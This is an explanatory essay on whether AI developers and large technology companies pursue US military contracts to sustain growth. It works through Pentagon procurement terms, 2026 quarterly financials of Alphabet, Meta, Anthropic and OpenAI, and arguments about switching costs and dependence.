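# Why AI and technology firms might turn to defence contracts for growth, and the case against that story

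## What is the claim, and what must one know about military buying to judge it?

The US Department of Defense buys more from private companies than any other part of the American government. The Trump administration now calls it the Department of War, and most people call it the Pentagon, after its headquarters. In fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), it committed $521 billion to contractors in unclassified deals, nearly two-thirds of all federal contract money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contracts’ 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record* (2026). Much of that money goes to a few arms makers. A prime contractor is any firm that contracts directly with the government, but "the primes" usually means the five largest: Lockheed Martin, RTX, Boeing, General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman.

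Companies that grew by selling advertising, office software and cloud computing now compete for some of this work, as do AI developers, the companies that train the leading general-purpose AI models. In July 2025 the Pentagon chose OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to build prototypes for it, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. A common story is that these firms turn to the military because they need growth.

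### How the industry left the Pentagon and came back

Military money helped build Silicon Valley. Fairchild Semiconductor, founded in 1957, had defence contracts for the silicon chips that gave the region its name, and the Pentagon's research agency paid for early work on computing and the internet, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*.

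The defence industry consolidated after the Cold War. In 1993 William Perry, then deputy secretary of defense, invited about two dozen arms executives to dinner and told them to plan for a lasting fall in military spending. The dinner became known as the Last Supper. Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995, Boeing took over McDonnell Douglas in 1997, and within about two decades more than 75 firms had become the present five.

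The technology companies of the 1990s sold to consumers instead. According to the Bulletin, by the early 2000s the founders of social networks and cloud services were earning too much from consumers and businesses to pursue Pentagon work, and the Iraq war and Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about government surveillance added distrust. Palantir, a data-analysis company that took about $2 million in early funding from the intelligence agencies' investment arm, was a rare exception.

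The return dates from about 2017, when the Pentagon launched Project Maven with Google, Palantir and others to use AI to analyse drone and satellite footage. Google pulled out in 2018 after staff protests, but Maven continued and grew.

There is good evidence that technology firms turned away from the Pentagon because consumers paid better. It is less certain that they came back because consumers no longer did, since their return also coincided with alarm about China, the war in Ukraine and, lately, an administration eager to buy.

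### Three versions of the claim

One version of the claim starts from saturation. Once nearly everyone who would use a search engine or an office suite already does, growth has to come from higher prices or from rivals' customers, so a platform company turns to the military as a new market. For this to be true, the old markets must be slowing and the military one must be big enough to matter. A company with $400 billion in yearly revenue needs $40 billion of new sales to grow by 10 percent, which is more than the $35 billion of Pentagon business that RTX, the second-largest military contractor, received in fiscal 2025 by Toh and Ayoub's count.

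Another version of the claim is that AI developers want a large buyer who will wait, because they pay for chips and data centres well before customers pay for the results. The commentator Philipp Dubach, in *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, estimated that OpenAI burned about $8 billion in 2025 and Anthropic $3–5 billion a year. He argued that government contracts bring in money for years at a time and do not disappear when a competitor releases a better model. Checking this requires comparing military revenue with the developers' capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres) and knowing how reliably the Pentagon pays.

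The remaining version of the claim does not depend on large contracts. A contract that adds almost nothing to Google's revenue might still carry a good margin, or bring security clearances and access to classified networks. Dubach also argues that the first lab to build a cleared workforce and secure facilities has a lead that rivals cannot quickly close. Small revenue figures do not refute this version, so its defenders need to say which benefit they mean and give some evidence that firms get it. It is also no longer a claim about growth from military sales, so someone who starts from saturated markets and turns to clearances when the revenue proves small is making a different argument.

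The claim is often mixed up with a different one, that technology companies will displace the old arms makers. Defense One (2024) relayed the analyst Byron Callan's view that software is "going to eat the military too." A PBS News interview about a book by Sharon Weinberger is titled *'Valley of Death' reveals how tech companies are replacing traditional defense contractors* (2026), which implies that the replacement is already under way. Perhaps it is, but that would not necessarily make large technology companies grow faster. Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous weapons, had $912 million of Pentagon business in fiscal 2025. It could take ten times that sum from Lockheed Martin and transform the arms industry without changing Microsoft's growth rate.

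### From a budget request to a company's sales

Arguments about defence contracts rely on sums of money, and news coverage mixes several kinds. To tell them apart, suppose the Army wants software to predict when its trucks will break down, and a made-up company, Northfield, sells it.

The president has asked Congress for $100 million for the project in the fiscal 2027 budget, but the request itself provides no money. The $1.5 trillion in *Top Military Contractors Poised to Profit from $1.5 Trillion Pentagon Budget*, from the watchdog group POGO, is also a request.

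Congress provides $80 million through an appropriation, which gives the Army legal authority to commit funds. That authority usually lapses if the Army leaves it unused for too long, according to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) guide to budget terms. If Congress has not passed the appropriation by October 1, when the fiscal year starts, it can pass a stopgap that typically holds funding at the previous year's level. Lockheed Martin warns its investors that stopgaps restrict new contracts and programme starts. Those restrictions would hurt a newcomer like Northfield more than an established supplier.

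In March 2027 the Army signs a five-year contract with a ceiling of $400 million, which is the most it may spend under the contract. Northfield will probably use that figure in its press release. On the same day the Army obligates $50 million, meaning that it legally commits itself to spending that amount. It keeps the other $30 million of the year's appropriation for testing and its own costs.

Northfield still has no revenue from the deal. It books revenue as it does the work, and by December it has done half of what the Army has ordered, so its 2027 accounts show $25 million. The government's payments, which budget officials call outlays, follow a separate schedule. Congress later trims the project's funding and provides none for fiscal 2031. Northfield spends that year finishing work that the Army had already funded.

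| Millions of dollars | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget request | 100 | 110 | 110 | 90 | 70 | 480 |
| Appropriation | 80 | 90 | 90 | 60 | 0 | 320 |
| Obligation to Northfield | 50 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 210 |
| Northfield's revenue (calendar year) | 25 | 55 | 60 | 50 | 20 | 210 |

The ceiling, at $400 million, appears in none of the rows. Northfield collects a little over half of it.

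The growth contribution of a line of business is its added revenue divided by the company's total revenue a year earlier. If Northfield's revenue was $1 billion in 2026, the Army contract contributes 2.5 percentage points of growth in 2027, rather than the 40 calculated from the ceiling. In 2029, the contract's best year for revenue, it brings in only $5 million more than the year before. In 2030 it reduces growth, although the Army still pays Northfield $50 million. A military customer that buys the same amount every year supports a company's revenue without making it grow, which people who recommend defence work for its stability tend to overlook.

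Contracts vary widely in how much of their ceiling is eventually obligated. Toh and Ayoub list Palantir's 2025 agreement with the Army at a ceiling of $10 billion with $71 million obligated, under 1 percent, but the agreement was less than a year old and can run for ten. Palantir's 2019 contract for Vantage, the Army's data platform, had reached $550 million of a possible $571 million. A ceiling can turn out to be a decent forecast, but it takes years to find out. Weapons orders also start with obligations well below their full value. Jones (2025), in *DoD Contracts*, reproduced a Pentagon notice of a $2.06 billion order for Lockheed Martin missile interceptors, with $285 million obligated at signing.

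### Which kind of contract, and whose

The type of deal is a strong clue to whether it will be funded next year. A program of record is a military programme with its own continuing line in the defence budget, so officials plan for it from year to year. Maven started as a pilot project and later became a program of record.

A prototype has no such line. The Pentagon often buys prototypes through "other transaction agreements", which are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. These agreements are quick and suit companies that have never dealt with government accounting, but one expert told the Bulletin that they were also a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals. When the prototype is finished, the company's income from it stops unless some office has budget for the next stage. A third common form of contract sets a ceiling but leaves the quantity open, and the military places orders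 over time. According to Dubach, such contracts account for roughly 56 percent of the Pentagon's contract award dollars.

None of these forms guarantees the money. Lockheed Martin's *Form 10-K*, the annual filing that US companies make for investors, warns that Congress usually funds contracts a year at a time even when the work lasts many years. The government can also end a contract for its own convenience, though it then generally pays the contractor's costs so far plus a profit on them. Dubach calls government revenue "politically protected", which is fair for a fighter jet with decades of orders behind it, but a first-year AI prototype has much less protection.

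Contract records credit all the money to the prime contractor, the firm that signs the contract, even the part it passes on to subcontractors. The military has had access to Anthropic's model, Claude, through Palantir's and Amazon's systems, so a search of prime contracts under Anthropic's name can miss some of what the Pentagon spends on Claude.

### Lockheed Martin's $76 billion

Toh and Ayoub write that Lockheed Martin "amassed $76 billion in contracting revenue" in fiscal 2025. Dubach puts the company's annual sales to all customers at $71 billion. A company can't earn more from one customer than from all its customers together, so at least one of these figures must not be what it seems.

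Part of the problem is that Dubach's figure is old. Lockheed Martin's sales were $71.0 billion in 2024 and $75.0 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. The newer number nearly closes the gap, but the company attributes only 63 percent of its 2025 sales, about $47 billion, to the Pentagon. Counting only Pentagon sales, the gap is about $29 billion, far wider than it first looked.

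The $76 billion is most likely a total of obligations, judging by the defence procurement data that Toh and Ayoub used, which record what the government commits and not what a company earns. A commitment for years of work counts in the year the government makes it. On September 3, 2025, the Army awarded Lockheed Martin a $9.8 billion contract for 1,970 Patriot interceptors, the largest in the history of the company's missile business (Lockheed Martin, 2025). On September 29, a day before the fiscal year closed, the company announced final agreement on up to 296 F-35 fighters, with deliveries starting in 2026 (Lockheed Martin, 2025). Whatever the Pentagon obligated on those deals by September 30 counts towards fiscal 2025, but most of the sales come later. The company's backlog, or orders still to fill, rose from the $179 billion it reported in October (Lockheed Martin, 2025) to a record $194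 billion at the end of the year (Lockheed Martin, 2026).

Timing cannot explain the whole gap, however. Quincy Institute's *Profits of War* puts Pentagon contract awards to Lockheed Martin at $313 billion over 2020–2024, or about $63 billion a year in 2025 dollars. Fiscal 2025 was therefore a high year, but the average is also well above $47 billion, and delays should largely even out over five years. Foreign orders probably make up much of the rest. Allied governments buy many American weapons through the Pentagon, which signs the contract with the manufacturer, so an order can appear in US contract data while the company counts the customer as foreign.

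A Brennan Center web explainer contains a similar slip about a number that bears more directly on AI. It has the Pentagon allocating at least $75 billion to AI-driven programmes since 2016, whereas Toh and Ayoub write more carefully that forecasts indicate costs "could surpass" that sum. Five of the amounts they list add up to $75 billion, but they are of different kinds. Three are contract ceilings: $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets, $10 billion for Palantir's Army agreement and $9 billion for cloud computing. Another $25 billion is an appropriation for the Golden Dome missile shield, only part of which is AI, and about $9 billion is what the Air Force plans to spend on autonomous aircraft by 2029. The headset contract went first to Microsoft, which never produced an effective prototype, and then to Anduril. Toh and Ayoub list $139 million obligated to Anduril against the $22 billion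 ceiling.

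## Where do these firms' revenues come from, and is their main business running out of growth?

The saturation version of the claim is that technology companies' main markets are filling up. Their accounts are the place to check this, and the latest cover the three months to September 30, 2026. Alphabet, the parent of Google, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earn most of their money from advertising. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the use of their AI models. All dollar figures in the table are revenue.

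| Company | Revenue in the quarter | Growth over a year earlier | Advertising share | Other revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $127.6 billion | 25% | Between 50% and 75% | 24% from cloud computing |
| Meta | $64.6 billion | 26% | 98% | 2% from everything else |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | About 1,130% | None | 79% usage fees, 21% subscriptions (first nine months of 2026) |
| OpenAI | $10.0 billion | Nearly 200% | About 2.5% | More than half of all revenue comes from businesses |

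Advertising brought in $63.06 billion (EconoTimes, *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth*, 2026) of Meta's $64.60 billion total revenue (Meta, 2026). For Alphabet, Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reports that Google Search brought in half of the company's revenue and the whole Google Services division three-quarters. That division also sells subscriptions and devices, so advertising's share lies between half and three-quarters.

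Anthropic's figures come from the papers it filed to sell shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from press reports of what it told investors, such as The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its advertising share is an estimate, based on OpenAI's statement in August that advertising was on track to bring in $1 billion a year, or $250 million a quarter (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Anthropic's lead is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests.

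Alphabet and Meta report revenue by product, not by type of buyer, so these figures can only set an upper limit on the military's share. Meta's limit is low, because everything it sold other than advertising came to $1.54 billion, or 2.4 percent of revenue, and consumers and businesses bought at least some of that. Alphabet's limit is of little use, because Google Cloud could in principle sell a great deal to governments without this showing in the totals. According to *Anthropic*, by the investor research site Sacra, no single customer supplied more than 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so the Pentagon's share was at most 10 percent.

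### Meta sells more ads and charges more for them

Meta's revenue in the quarter was $13.4 billion higher than a year earlier. That increase is nearly fifteen times the $912 million of Pentagon business Anduril had in all of fiscal 2025.

Advertising revenue is the number of ads shown multiplied by the average price of an ad. Meta showed 10 percent more ads than a year earlier and charged 14 percent more for each. Together these imply revenue growth of about 25 percent (1.10 × 1.14 = 1.254), which matches the reported 26 percent, allowing for rounding. Volume and price need separate treatment because a saturated company would lose growth in the number of ads well before it lost growth in their price.

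Meta can show more ads if more people use its apps, if they spend longer in them, or if it fits more ads into each minute. Population and the length of the day limit the first two, and too many ads will drive people away. If Meta had reached those limits, the number of ads would be roughly flat, but it grew 10 percent. That growth would be less reassuring if most of it came from fitting more ads into each minute, and the total does not separate that from growth in the audience.

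Price growth is weaker evidence against saturation. Meta sells ads by auction, so the average price rises when advertisers bid more. They may do that because the ads bring in more sales, because more advertisers are competing for the same space, or because of inflation. A company whose audience had stopped growing could still raise its revenue this way for years, but not forever. Once advertisers have moved all the money they are willing to move from television, print and rival websites, their spending on Meta can grow only about as fast as their own sales.

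Meta credits AI for some of the rise in both. It says advertisers who used its AI assistant's recommendations got nearly 5 percent more conversions (sales, sign-ups and the like) at the same cost for each, and raised their spending by 9 percent compared with similar businesses that did not. This comparison could overstate the assistant's effect, since a business that tries a new advertising tool may already have been planning to spend more. Meta did not say how much of its total growth came from AI. It forecast revenue of $73 billion to $76 billion for the last quarter of 2026, in line with what analysts expected.

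### Google's ads are slowing while its cloud doubles

Alphabet's results offer more support for the saturation story. Paid clicks on Google's ads rose 8 percent in the third quarter and the average cost of a click rose 4 percent, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Together those increases account for the 12 percent growth in search revenue. Clicks grew 11 percent over the first nine months of the year, so their growth slowed over the summer. The number of ads that Google placed on other companies' websites fell 14 percent. YouTube's advertising revenue grew 9 percent, according to *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (Cobb, 2026).

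Growth in clicks on Google's ads is slowing, even though people seem to be searching more. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. The AI-written answers at the top of the page may be giving people less reason to click. That would threaten the way Google charges for ads, but it would not mean that its market is full.

Each business's contribution to growth can be calculated from the reported growth rates. Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and AI tools, grew 103 percent to $30.7 billion and contributed about 15 of Alphabet's 25 percentage points of growth. Google Services contributed about 9, including between 6 and 7 from search. A defender of the saturation story could fairly say that Alphabet would be growing at around 10 percent with only its older business, and that it needed a new market to grow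 faster.

Google has found a growth market, mostly among other companies that want AI. Google Cloud's operating income rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion in a year. The Pentagon can be one of its customers, but a division growing this fast is not short of buyers.

Google may have won some of its growth from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which also rent out computing, so its results don't prove that theirs are as strong. Still, demand is high enough that AI developers rent from one another. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI, supplies Anthropic with data-centre capacity for $1.25 billion a month, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a blog post by capefearadvisors that takes the figure from SpaceX's prospectus. At that price SpaceX would earn $15 billion a year from a single commercial customer. The agreement runs to May 2029, though either side can cancel it with ninety days'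 notice.

### Profitable companies that spend more than they take in

A company can grow quickly and still run short of cash. Free cash flow is the money a business brings in from its operations, less its capital expenditure. Meta's fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Meta's free cash flow fell because its capital expenditure on data centres, chips and other equipment rose by more than its operating cash flow did. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that capital expenditure rose from $19.4 billion to $34.9 billion. Adding free cash flow back to those figures gives operating cash flow of about $30.0 billion in the earlier quarter and $32.8 billion in the later one.

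Meta's operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, also fell by half, from 40 percent to 20 percent, mostly because of a legal settlement rather than AI. In August Meta settled with 52 attorneys general over the effects of social media on teenagers and took a charge of $9.9 billion. Without that charge, Gerut reports, operating income would have been $22.9 billion instead of $13.0 billion, which would have made the margin about 35 percent. The settlement therefore accounts for about 15 of the 20 points. The other 5 came from ordinary costs, which rose by about 36 percent while revenue rose by 26 percent.

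AI spending will add more to companies' expenses in the coming years, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over the years in which the company uses it, even though the company pays upfront. Meta expects to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion in 2026, which will reduce its reported profits for years.

Alphabet is in the same position on a larger scale. It spent $51.4 billion on capital expenditure, 121 percent of the cash from its operations, which left its free cash flow at minus $9.1 billion, according to Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). In the same quarter it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, a form of debt. Its operating income still grew by 30 percent.

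There is good evidence that spending has outrun cash, but very little that growth has stopped. People often treat these as one problem, although they call for different remedies. A company whose market is full needs new customers, while one that is spending more than it brings in can cut its spending. Meta could have brought its free cash flow back to zero by cutting the quarter's capital expenditure by 6 percent, and Alphabet by cutting about 18 percent, but both chose to keep building.

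The amounts are also so large that any one customer would find it hard to close the gap. Melissa Otto of S&P Global expects technology companies' spending on infrastructure to rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. The 2026 figure is about 50% more than the $521 billion that the Pentagon obligated to all contractors in unclassified deals in fiscal 2025.

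### Anthropic's growth and its commitments

AI developers have no older, profitable business to fall back on, so they are the better test of whether a company needs a patient buyer. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, gave results to the end of June. An amendment on November 2 added third-quarter results.

Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Its quarterly growth rate fell sharply, from 144 percent to 47 percent (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Even at 47 percent a quarter, revenue would more than quadruple in a year. Anthropic says price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, so competition is already having some effect.

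Sacra puts Anthropic's revenue at $80 billion, but this is an annualised run rate, an estimate of what the company would take in over a year at its October pace. Its actual revenue over the twelve months to September was much lower, at $35.3 billion. Of this, $33.2 billion came from the first three quarters of 2026. The last quarter of 2025 added about $2.0 billion, since revenue for all of 2025 was $4.6 billion, of which $2.5 billion came before October. A separate disclosure that customers who each spent at least $100,000 over those twelve months supplied $26.1 billion, or 74 percent of revenue, implies the same total.

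There are more than 11,900 of these customers, and about 250 spent over $10 million. Net revenue retention was around 900 percent, which means existing customers were spending about nine times what they had spent a year before. The five largest customers brought in about 25 percent of revenue over the first nine months but 21 percent in the third quarter, so their share is falling. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms, and it would lose that money if it enforced its rules fully.

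Anthropic reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter, but $21.9 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge, mostly because the value of investors' notes convertible into its shares had risen. Its operating loss was $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic attributes the swing mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs more than long-term capacity, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

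Over the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. Dubach argued for government contracts on the assumption that the company was burning $3–5 billion a year. By this measure, which excludes capital expenditure, it was no longer burning cash.

The argument for a patient buyer still has some force because of Anthropic's future spending commitments. The company has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. About $447 billion of that falls before 2031, a little over $100 billion a year, and $69.8 billion falls in the twelve months after September 2026. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would bring in $67.8 billion over a year, slightly less than that first year's commitments. Its customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of work that it had yet to do. Most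 of its income comes from usage fees, and customers who find a cheaper model can use Anthropic's less.

A buyer who signed up for ten years would help with that mismatch in a way that a fast-growing app developer cannot. But a military customer paying $1 billion a year, slightly more than Anduril's Pentagon business, would cover only about 1 percent of Anthropic's average yearly commitments up to 2031. Anthropic raised far more from the stock market, $81.3 billion, when it went public in November, and SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). With the $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit that it already had in September, Anthropic could pay the first year's commitments three times over. Investors may be less willing next time, and a company that expects this has a reason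 to look for steadier money now.

### OpenAI turns to businesses and advertisers

OpenAI comes closer to being a company that must find new revenue. Its revenue grew by 18 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and almost 50 percent in the third. Yet its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, or $1.09 for each dollar of revenue. That figure excludes employees' stock, which cost another $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 金融界 that relayed the Wall Street Journal. Including stock, the quarter's loss was about $13.5 billion. An operating loss is not the same as cash spent, but these figures are hard to reconcile with Dubach's estimate that OpenAI burned $8 billion in all of 2025.

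The losses are at least shrinking as a share of revenue. In the second quarter OpenAI lost $1.50 for every dollar it earned.

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has more than a billion weekly users, most of whom presumably pay nothing. If any AI developer has reason to worry about a saturated consumer market, it is OpenAI. The company cut prices to win business customers, and its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that they now supplied most of its revenue. In February it began showing ads in ChatGPT, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once described as a last resort. By August the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, roughly as much as Anduril's Pentagon business.

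### Diversifying before growth stops

None of this, including the 26 percent growth rate, rebuts a more careful argument for military work. Advertising depends on the economy, and regulators and courts can change its rules suddenly, so on this view a sensible company would look for other income while its main business is still healthy.

The risks are real. Meta's annual revenue fell in 2022, when advertisers cut back. Federal judges ruled in 2024 and 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised search and parts of the market for advertising technology. Meta may pay the states up to $18.6 billion under the August settlement. On the day it published its third-quarter results, a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay another $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. That is more than Meta's operating income for the quarter, even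 before deducting the settlement charge. Meta plans to appeal.

But new revenue protects a company from some of these dangers more than others. A fine for past conduct costs the same whoever the company's customers are. New revenue does help in a recession, or when a court or a privacy law makes ads less valuable, but how much it helps depends on its size. Meta's advertising now brings in about $250 billion a year. To make up for a 10 percent fall, it would need about $25 billion from other sources, which is about 70 percent of RTX's Pentagon business in fiscal 2025.

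Meta itself lists more modest possible sources of new revenue, namely commerce fees and subscriptions connected with Muse, its personal AI agent. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse in its first six weeks. Government revenue also carries political risk. Anthropic, for example, warns investors in its prospectus about its dispute with the Pentagon (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

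Diversification makes more sense for the smaller companies. A contract that paid $1 billion a year would equal 0.4 percent of Meta's revenue at the third quarter's pace, and 2.5 percent of OpenAI's, or about as much as OpenAI's advertising revenue.

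## What is the economic argument for seeking military revenue?

A contract worth $1 billion a year would barely change Meta's growth. People who recommend military work to companies of that size must therefore show that a dollar from the Pentagon is worth more than a dollar from an advertiser. They argue that military revenue costs little to earn, lasts longer, continues when other customers stop paying, helps to win those customers, or raises the share price. Each claim can be true without the others.

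Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, and its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, are the software industry's best-known advocates of defence work. Much of their case is patriotic. Karp's book *The Technological Republic* (2025), written with Nicholas Zamiska, argues that software companies owe the country help with its defence. Venture investors make a commercial case. In *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies*, Hays (2024) quoted Erica Brescia of Redpoint Ventures, who said that Pentagon contracts bring in large sums each year and make a company's market position easier to defend. Dubach agrees that the contracts are lucrative but expects the money to change the companies that take it.

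### Selling the same model again

An AI developer pays to train a model once and can then sell it to any number of customers. The gain from one more customer is what that customer pays, less the cost of running the model for them, less whatever extra it costs to serve them:

Gain = price − running cost − extra cost of serving the military

Suppose a made-up developer, Larkspur, has spent $2 billion training a model, and the Army offers $60 million a year to use it. Each year, the computing to answer the Army's queries costs $20 million, and meeting its additional requirements, mostly for security, costs another $25 million, so Larkspur gains $15 million. This calculation leaves out the $2 billion because Larkspur has spent it whether or not the Army signs.

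The security costs hardly depend on how much the Army uses the model. If the Army sends half the planned queries and pays half as much, Larkspur still spends $25 million on security and loses money. It breaks even at 62.5 percent of the planned use. A second military customer improves the result a great deal, because it can share the cleared staff and secure servers. In the table, the Navy signs an identical contract and adds only $5 million to the security costs.

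| Millions of dollars a year (invented) | Price | Running cost | Extra cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army, full use | 60 | 20 | 25 | 15 |
| Army, half use | 30 | 10 | 25 | −5 |
| Army and Navy, full use | 120 | 40 | 30 | 50 |

A company that loses money on its first military customer may therefore be right to look for a second. "Once you get in, you want to expand," a former Pentagon official told Hays.

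Some evidence suggests that the military buys nearly the same product as everyone else. Matthew Petti reports in the magazine Reason that an official told CNN the chatbots at US Special Operations Command were "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". But the economic argument for seeking military revenue is stronger for ordinary software than for AI. Supplying one more user of defence software costs close to nothing, according to Pejic's *The defense tech disruptors*, whereas an AI developer needs computing power for every answer.

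That matters most when chips are scarce. Suppose a bank would also pay Larkspur $60 million for the same amount of computing, but needs only $4 million of extra support. Larkspur would gain $36 million from the bank. If it can serve only one customer, choosing the Army would leave it $21 million worse off. Such shortages do happen, and Anthropic has had to rent expensive computing at short notice.

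### The Navy's cloud and the cost of leaving

A contract is worth more if the customer would find it expensive to leave when it ends. The US Navy has estimated what leaving Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, would cost its Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which buys and maintains ships and keeps test data, readiness reports and wargaming tools there. In September 2025 the Pentagon gave Microsoft an order to keep that system running, without inviting rivals to compete. The order runs for one year with two optional years, and officials expected it to be worth $64.6 million in all.

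NAVSEA's *Justification & Approval for Federal Acquisition Regulation Subpart 16.5 Acquisitions* explains the decision. Engineers had built the system from Azure's own databases, encryption-key store and monitoring tools, and the Navy's security officials had approved that exact arrangement. Another provider would have to rebuild the system and win the approvals again while the Navy paid to keep the old one running. Fifteen Navy groups depended on the system. In April 2025 NAVSEA asked Amazon, Google and Oracle whether they could take over, and all three said they could not support the full system as it stood or in the time available.

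Moving the Navy from Microsoft to another provider would have cost an estimated $80 million and taken at least 36 months, according to *G2 Ops, Inc* (2026), a Government Accountability Office ruling on a protest against the Microsoft order. Even if Google had offered three years of free service, moving would have cost the Navy about $15 million more than staying. The new system would have been ready only as Microsoft's order ran out.

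This is a very strong example of a captive customer, but Microsoft could not charge whatever it liked. Officials planned to check its offer against a price list based on what it charges commercial customers. The order is also worth only about $22 million a year. Amazon received a similar order from the same command, worth $76 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon, Microsoft Cloud Services Orders Withstand G2’s Protests* (2026).

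G2 Ops, the small business that had run the system for the Navy, lost the work. It told GAO that Microsoft had refused several requests to renew its licence to resell Azure. GAO denied its protest, and G2 Ops then sued, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft’s Cloud Award Violates Research Program, Suit Says* (2026). The cost of switching protected Microsoft, which owned the platform, but not G2 Ops, which ran the system on it.

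A defence contract could protect an AI developer from competitors or leave it easy to replace. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, point out that Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven. The platform holds the military's data, and the models from Anthropic and OpenAI are tools inside it. If the Pentagon can swap one model for another while keeping the platform, Palantir gets most of the protection. Toh and Mullins also report that the military has struggled to remove Claude from important systems since February 2026, which suggests that models have some protection too, though not enough to stop the Pentagon from deciding to remove it.

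A large contract can also be cancelled before the customer comes to depend on it. In 2019 the Pentagon chose Microsoft for a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, then scrapped it in 2021 after years of disputes among the bidders (Fortune, 2021). Its replacement is open to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and according to Dubach the four shared more than $3.9 billion of orders in its first three years. The Pentagon later cancelled the Air Force's $1.4 billion Cloud One contract. A former official told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*DOD Canceled the Air Force’s $1.4B ‘Cloud One’ Contract*) that the programme had never had enough customers to pay for the staff it needed.

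Buyers that become locked in to one supplier can learn to avoid it. NAVSEA promised to build future parts of its system with open standards so that it could move them between providers, though Washington Technology's *Navy awards Microsoft sole-source cloud contract, admits vendor lock-in risk* (2025) notes that Microsoft was the only choice for now. In December 2025 the Navy gave cloud orders to Google and Oracle after a competition (Gamboa and Nguyen, *Department of the Navy Awards Cloud Computing Task Orders*, 2025), so Microsoft's hold on the existing system did not win it these orders.

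### Dubach: the seller gets stuck as well

Dubach's larger claim is that military revenue draws companies in and keeps them dependent on it. A developer that wants classified work has to hire cleared staff and open secure facilities, which it must run separately from the rest of the company. By his figures, a security clearance takes 243 days on average, which keeps late rivals out. Having paid for all this, the company looks for more classified work to spread the cost, just as Larkspur would. Its managers and research plans then start to adapt to the customer, and ethical objections carry less weight each year.

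His model is Lockheed, which began by building civilian aircraft and now, he calculates, earns 92.5 percent of its revenue from governments. That shift took about fifty years, and he expects AI developers to make it faster. He also cites OpenAI's appointment of Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, to its board, and its advertisements for defence sales staff with targets above $2 million a year. The advertisements show that OpenAI wants defence work, but they are little evidence that it depends on it, since OpenAI took in $2 million roughly every half hour in the third quarter of 2026.

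Small firms offer better examples. The venture investor Clayton Williams told the journalist Sharon Weinberger that five years ago all his drone companies hoped to make deliveries for Walmart, and that they now get 90 percent of their revenue from the military. This fits Dubach's account, although the companies may have changed course because the delivery business never developed, in which case military revenue kept them in business.

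Two facts that Dubach cites weaken his argument. Governments provided 58.2 percent of revenue at Palantir, the company he thinks AI developers are copying, in 2021, but 53.7 percent in 2025, as its commercial sales grew. And 17,000 American companies left the defence industry between 2011 and 2015. Many firms leave or are pushed out, and a history that starts from Lockheed will miss them. Military revenue probably does attract companies whose civilian business is weak, but a developer growing as fast as Anthropic has other sources of growth.

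Dubach admits being more confident about the direction than the timing. That makes the claim hard to test, because an AI developer that gets 2 percent of its revenue from government could be at the start of Lockheed's path or not on it at all.

### Customers who keep buying in a slump

Companies cut their advertising and software budgets in a recession, while Congress sets military spending for other reasons. So the Pentagon might keep ordering even if investors lost their enthusiasm for AI and businesses cancelled their subscriptions. Hays reported in 2024 that few people expected serious cuts to the defence budget, particularly to its AI spending.

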